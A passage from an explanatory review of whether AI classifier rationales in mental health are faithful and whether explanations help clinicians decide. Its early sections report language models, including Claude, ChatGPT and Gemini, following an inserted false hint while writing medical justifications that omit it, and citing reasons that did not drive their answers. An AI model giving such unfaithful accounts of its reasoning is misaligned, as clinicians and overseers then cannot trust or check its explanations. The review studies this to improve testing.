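| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 27% | 28% |

The most accurate model did not give the most faithful reasons. Reasons for correct answers were also less faithful than reasons for wrong ones. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer in 21% of cases where the model had been right and 40% where it had been wrong. The difference was statistically significant for five of the six models. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then write a respectable justification for it.

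One of two other possible explanations is random variation. If the deletion runs used the same settings as the repeat runs, OpenBioLLM would have changed its answer about as often with nothing deleted. Models' answers probably vary more on questions they get wrong, which would raise the figure for wrong answers. In the paper's worked example, one of the concepts counted as a real cause is DiGeorge syndrome, which was GPT-4o-mini's diagnosis. The case as printed never mentions the syndrome, so it is unclear what deleting it could have removed.

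The other is redundancy, which can also hide a repeated symptom from deletion tests on word scores. A model that counted symptoms perfectly could cite seven of the nine symptoms of depression, including both core ones, and score zero, because the patient would still meet the criteria with any one of them removed. Easy questions are the most likely to offer several sufficient clues, and their answers did change least. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on each step's influence.

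These objections weaken the claim that most cited reasons are decorative, but they don't make the reasons trustworthy. Bolla and colleagues found that symptoms had the lowest pass rate of the categories they compared, at 19% against 32% for anatomy, and psychiatric rationales consist mostly of symptoms. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%, so agreement on answers doesn't make the reasons trustworthy either. Some of the difference between the lists must come from wording, since a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 13% when it answered the same question again.

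Afolabi and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss because the researchers introduced the cause themselves. They added a line falsely stating that a particular option was correct. Claude chose the wrong option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it about half the time. The explanations that left it out gave a medical argument for an answer that the model had most likely taken from the hint.

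Mental health text often contains hints about the diagnosis. A referral letter may include "GP suspects depression", and a chatbot user may ask "This sounds like bipolar, doesn't it?" A developer can test whether such hints influence a model by adding them to texts with known diagnoses. If the score changes but the model's rationale doesn't mention the hint, the rationale isn't a reliable account of how the model reached the score.

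If a classifier outputs a score, the developer can make the deletion test fairer than it was in the two studies. Comparing scores instead of final answers detects a passage whose deletion moves the probability from 0.80 to 0.60 without changing the label. Rerunning the unchanged text several times shows how much the score varies without any deletion, so the developer can look for changes larger than this variation. Deleting the cited passages together, as well as one at a time, shows whether they matter jointly.

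### The three checks on the invented rationale

Suppose ten runs on the unchanged message give scores between 0.77 and 0.83. The developer then removes each cited sentence in turn.

| Claim in the rationale | Is the quotation in the message? | Does it support the claim? | Score without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slept badly for weeks | Yes | Yes | 0.78 |
| Excessive guilt | Yes | Yes | 0.60 |
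| Low mood | Yes | Yes, since clinicians accept emptiness | 0.77 |
| Lost interest in daily life | No | – | – |
| History of depression | Yes | No, the sister has the diagnosis | 0.35 |

Only the claim about guilt passes all three checks. The claim about loss of interest fails the search, and a reader who sees the full sentence rejects the claim about a history of depression. The claims about sleep and mood are true, and a psychiatrist should follow them up, but on their own they made no measurable difference to the score.

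When a false claim turns out to have driven the score, the tool should withhold the score as well as the claim. If the developer deleted only the two false claims, the rationale would list three genuine symptoms with accurate quotations, and a clinician reading it would find no errors. But the score beside it would still be 0.80, and most of that would still come from the sister's diagnosis, which the psychiatrist could no longer see.

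## Testing whether explanations improve clinical decisions

A rationale can pass all three of these checks without helping a psychiatrist diagnose patients. To find out whether an explanation is useful in a clinic, researchers have to compare the decisions clinicians make with and without it.

### Liking, trusting, following and deciding better

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is whether clinicians like an explanation, meaning that they rate it as clear or useful. Fong and colleagues measured only this when they asked 28 experts to score CHiRPE's displays. The other three are whether clinicians trust the tool's output, whether their final decisions match its advice, and whether they make more correct decisions. To measure the last, researchers have to compare decisions with a reference, such as a diagnosis from a structured interview.

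Suppose the patient who wrote the invented message turns out to have an anxiety disorder rather than depression. A psychiatrist who liked the fluent rationale, trusted the classifier and accepted its 0.80 score for depression would have made the wrong diagnosis.

Trust is an especially poorly defined measure. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. Sometimes trust is little more than agreement with the AI's output. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised clinicians' trust in a melanoma classifier by an average of 17.5%. But the average trust score was 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the classifier's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. One of the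 psychologists who tried PrISM also said they trusted it because they agreed with it.

The melanoma display also showed how certain the classifier was, but this made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. A clinic that asks for a measure of uncertainty, as the checklist recommends, can't assume that its staff will treat uncertain predictions with more caution.

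### An experiment that separates the four

The most informative experiment has clinicians judge cases in three conditions: alone, with the classifier's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. The researchers know the right answer for every case and include some cases where the prediction is wrong. After each case, clinicians record their decision and their confidence, and rate how useful the display was. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding the explanation.

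The invented table below shows results for 100 patients, each of whom either has depression or doesn't. The classifier is right about 80 of them.

| Condition | Right decisions, classifier right (80 patients) | Right decisions, classifier wrong (20 patients) | All right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| With the prediction | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| With the prediction and an explanation | 72 | 6 | 78 |

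Overall accuracy rises at each step, but the explanation halves the number of right decisions about the 20 patients whom the classifier got wrong. It makes clinicians agree more often with both right predictions, from 80% to 90%, and wrong ones, from 40% to 70%. Reporting only the last column would hide this harm and make the explanation look worth recommending.

The overall gain also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the same clinicians used the tool in a clinic where it was right about only 65 of every 100 patients, they would make 70 right decisions alone, about 73 with the prediction, and about 69 with the prediction and explanation. With these agreement rates, adding the explanation helps more than the prediction alone only if the classifier is right more than 75% of the time. A useful explanation would raise agreement with right predictions and lower it with wrong ones.

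Some experiments can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance. A study also needs enough wrong predictions. To detect a fall in right decisions from 60% to 30%, as in the table, it needs about 40 decisions on wrongly classified patients in each condition. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, it needs nearly 400. If the classifier is wrong about one patient in five, detecting the smaller fall takes nearly 2,000 decisions per condition in total, and more if each clinician makes several, because those decisions aren't independent.

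The order of the conditions can also bias the results. A clinician who judges the same patient three times in a row may improve just from reconsidering the case. Researchers can avoid this by rotating cases, so that some clinicians see a given patient with the explanation and others see that patient without it.

An extra condition can test whether clinicians use the reasons at all. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) kept the recommended insulin dose but replaced the reasons for it with shuffled ones, without telling the clinicians. If clinicians follow advice just as readily when the reasons are nonsense, the reasons aren't helping them check it. A study of a depression classifier could similarly replace the rationale that reveals the sister's diagnosis with a fluent one about sleep and guilt.

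### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested advice on treatment rather than diagnosis. They gave 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, short descriptions of people with depression who had not improved on a first antidepressant. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model. The researchers had actually written the recommendations themselves, and a third were wrong.

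Five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The clinicians' accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose. A wrong recommendation was the drug with the lowest score, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. A placebo explanation was only a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that contributed to the prediction. The last kind gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

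| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All recommendations | 0.384 | 0.299 |

The clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 without advice and averaged 0.356 with it, so the average alone would suggest that the tool had no effect. However, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 0.058, while right advice raised it by 0.027, a gain that could be due to chance. At those rates, the gains and losses cancel out when the tool is right about two times in three, as it was in this experiment. Clinicians who accepted every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

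The experiment supports the conclusion that wrong advice harmed decisions and that none of the explanations reliably prevented this. Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that wrong advice with a feature explanation scored 0.262, significantly worse than no advice. But wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, and the difference is about what chance would produce, so the result doesn't show that the explanation caused the harm.

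The clinicians' impressions were a poor guide to how the advice affected their decisions. Their confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. They rated wrong advice as slightly less helpful than right advice (3.40 against 3.52), but the wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning found the recommendations more useful but followed them less and chose worse drugs.

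That last pattern may partly reflect careless answers. Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning matched the recommendation only 5% of the time, close to the 4% expected from picking one of the 24 drugs at random. The researchers recruited participants over two days through social media and offered a $20 gift card. Careless answers would make the effects of advice look smaller than they are.

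### What psychiatrists think of AI advice

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) found that psychiatrists tended to be less receptive to advice when they believed it came from an AI system. The study recruited 83 psychiatrists and residents in Ontario, most of them at one hospital. They read notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression and social anxiety. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, either of which could be good or bad. One bad recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was working. Half the participants believed an AI system had produced the summaries and recommendations, and the other half believed the patient's own psychiatrist had written them.

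| Material | Average rating if "from AI" | Average rating if "from her psychiatrist" |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.07 | 3.48 |
| Right recommendations | 3.13 | 3.61 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.75 | 1.86 |

The text was identical in both groups, so the label alone lowered the ratings by up to half a point out of 5. Calling this a bias against AI may be unfair, because a treating psychiatrist would know things about the patient that a program reading the notes wouldn't.

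The participants noticed bad recommendations much more easily than bad summaries. Wrong recommendations scored 1.57 points lower than right ones, but bad summaries scored only 0.65 points lower than good ones, even though one bad summary left out side effects and serious stresses in the patient's life. Years of experience made little difference to the ratings, but the groups were small. Everyone also saw the same notes in the same order.

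Maslej and colleagues point out that ratings like these can't establish whether psychiatrists would resist wrong advice. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians also rated wrong advice lower, but it still made their choices worse.

Clinicians' reports of what they did can be equally unreliable. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, asked 22 physicians, 13 of them psychiatrists, to choose an antidepressant before and after seeing predicted chances of recovery and side effects. One display showed only the probabilities. Another ranked the drugs by a weighted sum, using weights that senior psychiatrists had fixed, and a third let the physicians set the weights with sliders. The physicians rated the sliders most useful, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for fixed weights and 3.27 for probabilities alone.

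Thirteen of the 22 physicians reported that the sliders had changed their choice. The software recorded first choices for about 18 of the 22 and a change in six, so even if all the unrecorded physicians had changed their minds, the total would be only about ten. It recorded about five changes with plain probabilities and about three with fixed weights, too few to rank the displays. The study also had no right answer to compare choices with, so it can't show whether any change was an improvement. One psychiatrist objected to fixed weights because weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing".

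### A classifier that underlines its evidence

The study closest to mental health text classification concerns autism in children. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software called ADIS, which splits a child's records into sentences and uses a version of BERT to label those that match any of seven DSM-5 criteria. ADIS underlines these sentences in a different colour for each criterion and suggests a diagnosis by applying the DSM-5 rule about how many criteria a child must meet. In Joyce and colleagues' terms, the labelling is opaque, but any clinician can follow the last step.

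Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each reviewed four real cases, two using ADIS and two without it. The researchers included two cases in which they knew ADIS's suggestion was wrong.

| Condition | Right decisions by trainees | Right decisions by trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Without ADIS | 13 of 20 | 15 of 22 |
| With ADIS, suggestion right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
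| With ADIS, suggestion wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The clinicians were right in 57% of decisions with ADIS and 67% without it, but the difference could be due to chance. They were somewhat more confident with ADIS, and just as confident when its suggestion was wrong as when it was right. About 90% thought most people would learn to use it very quickly.

The trainees' score of 0 out of 4 is alarming, but the sample is tiny, and their true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be as high as 60%. Leroy and colleagues conclude that the tool can help inexperienced clinicians when it is right, but trainees were right 69% of the time with a correct suggestion and 65% with no tool at all. Because nobody saw a suggestion without the underlining, the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the suggestion.

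One case suggests why underlining may fail to protect against errors. The researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child, whom they called River, had autism, but ADIS wrongly suggested that River did not. Two of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the same text without it. Underlining draws attention to the evidence a classifier has found. Any contrary evidence it missed is in the unmarked sentences, where a hurried reader is least likely to look. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes these omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, from commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it.

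### Evidence from general medicine

None of these psychiatric experiments tested enough incorrect predictions, with and without explanations, to show whether explanations improve clinical decisions. Larger experiments in other branches of medicine mostly used images, so their results apply to text classifiers only by analogy.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan, 2023) describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from an ordinary model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. For half of the clinicians, a heatmap on the chest X-ray showed which areas had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added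 to or subtracted from that figure.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction. Even with a 7.2-point reduction, clinicians would have done about four points worse with the biased model than with no model.

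A smaller experiment also found that explanations added little. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when shown a model's prediction, and 88.5% when shown the prediction and a heatmap.

Reviews of whether explanations increase clinicians' trust report mixed results. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies, all with a moderate or higher risk of bias. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation. The most worrying result came from one of those two, a study of 41 physicians and pharmacists who prescribe chemotherapy. They accepted recommendations more readily when they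 came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them spot the wrong ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls this the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust advice they should reject.

### When explanations helped

The clearest success is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats. Compared with the group working alone, accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher for radiologists given only a diagnosis and 2.5 points higher for those given a list of five possible diagnoses, but both differences could be due to chance. Accuracy was 12.2 points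 higher for those given a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Part of this gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only an answer. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this restriction also removed many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

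The formats differed most when GPT-4 was wrong. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with about 30% of diagnoses given alone or with step-by-step reasoning, but about 80% of those at the top of a list. A list may give the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives. This is a concern for psychiatry, where a ranked list of possible conditions seems the cautious choice and suits the US rules better than a single label. Radiologists can compare the claims in step-by-step reasoning with the scan, and psychiatrists could compare them with quotations shown in their full sentences.

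Clinicians' experience affects both the benefit and the risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment with 223 physicians in which marks on an X-ray improved the diagnoses of emergency and internal medicine doctors but not those of radiologists, who needed less help. Less experienced clinicians also have less knowledge to rely on when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without explanations, and the first ten were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest.

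Explanations also seem to help with ambiguous cases. Kelly and colleagues cite *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), in which explanations helped clinicians interpret unclear cases and supported less experienced staff, but also risked confirming what clinicians already believed. The paper also reports that some participants rushed. A classifier is likely to make more of its mistakes on ambiguous cases, so before relying on this benefit, a clinic should want evidence from ambiguous cases where the prediction was wrong.

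### After a clinic starts using the tool

Unlike the participants in all these experiments, clinicians in a real clinic are busy and can question the patient. The one randomised trial in this area that took place during actual care, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), covered 596 clinical encounters with 561 patients. When a statistical model identified a patient at high risk of a suicide attempt, the software either interrupted the clinician with a pop-up or displayed the alert without interrupting. The pop-up prompted significantly more in-person risk assessments, which is evidence that clinicians followed the alert. The trial didn't test explanations, and its researchers call for larger trials to test whether such alerts reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

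Alerts also create work. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (2020) identifies the main factors as the alert threshold, the response to repeated alerts about the same patient, and the number of flagged patients clinicians were already worried about. A clinic can record all three from its first week. If most alerts concern patients a clinician has already assessed, the tool is mostly adding work without providing new information.

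Clinics can just as easily record how often clinicians override the tool, but a low rate is reassuring only if the classifier is almost always right. If local testing shows that a classifier is wrong about 20% of patients and clinicians override it for 5%, they must be accepting wrong labels for at least 15%. The clinic should calculate this minimum separately for trainees and senior staff.

To find out which accepted labels were wrong, the clinic needs someone who hasn't seen the classifier's output to conduct structured interviews with a random sample of patients. The sample has to include patients the classifier didn't flag, because otherwise nobody would discover the ones it missed. Finding missed patients takes many interviews. If 1% of unflagged patients have the condition, interviewing 100 of them would turn up about one.

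Clinics can also make over-reliance less likely by having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's score. Maslej and colleagues report that delaying advice can reduce reliance on wrong recommendations, though nobody had explored how it would affect decisions in psychiatry. The recorded judgements would also let the clinic identify every case in which the tool changed a clinician's mind and focus the interviews on those cases.

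That record is also useful when developers retrain the classifier on the clinic's own diagnoses. If a psychiatrist accepted a wrong label, the next version will learn it as correct. Developers can avoid this by training only on diagnoses that clinicians made before they saw the score.
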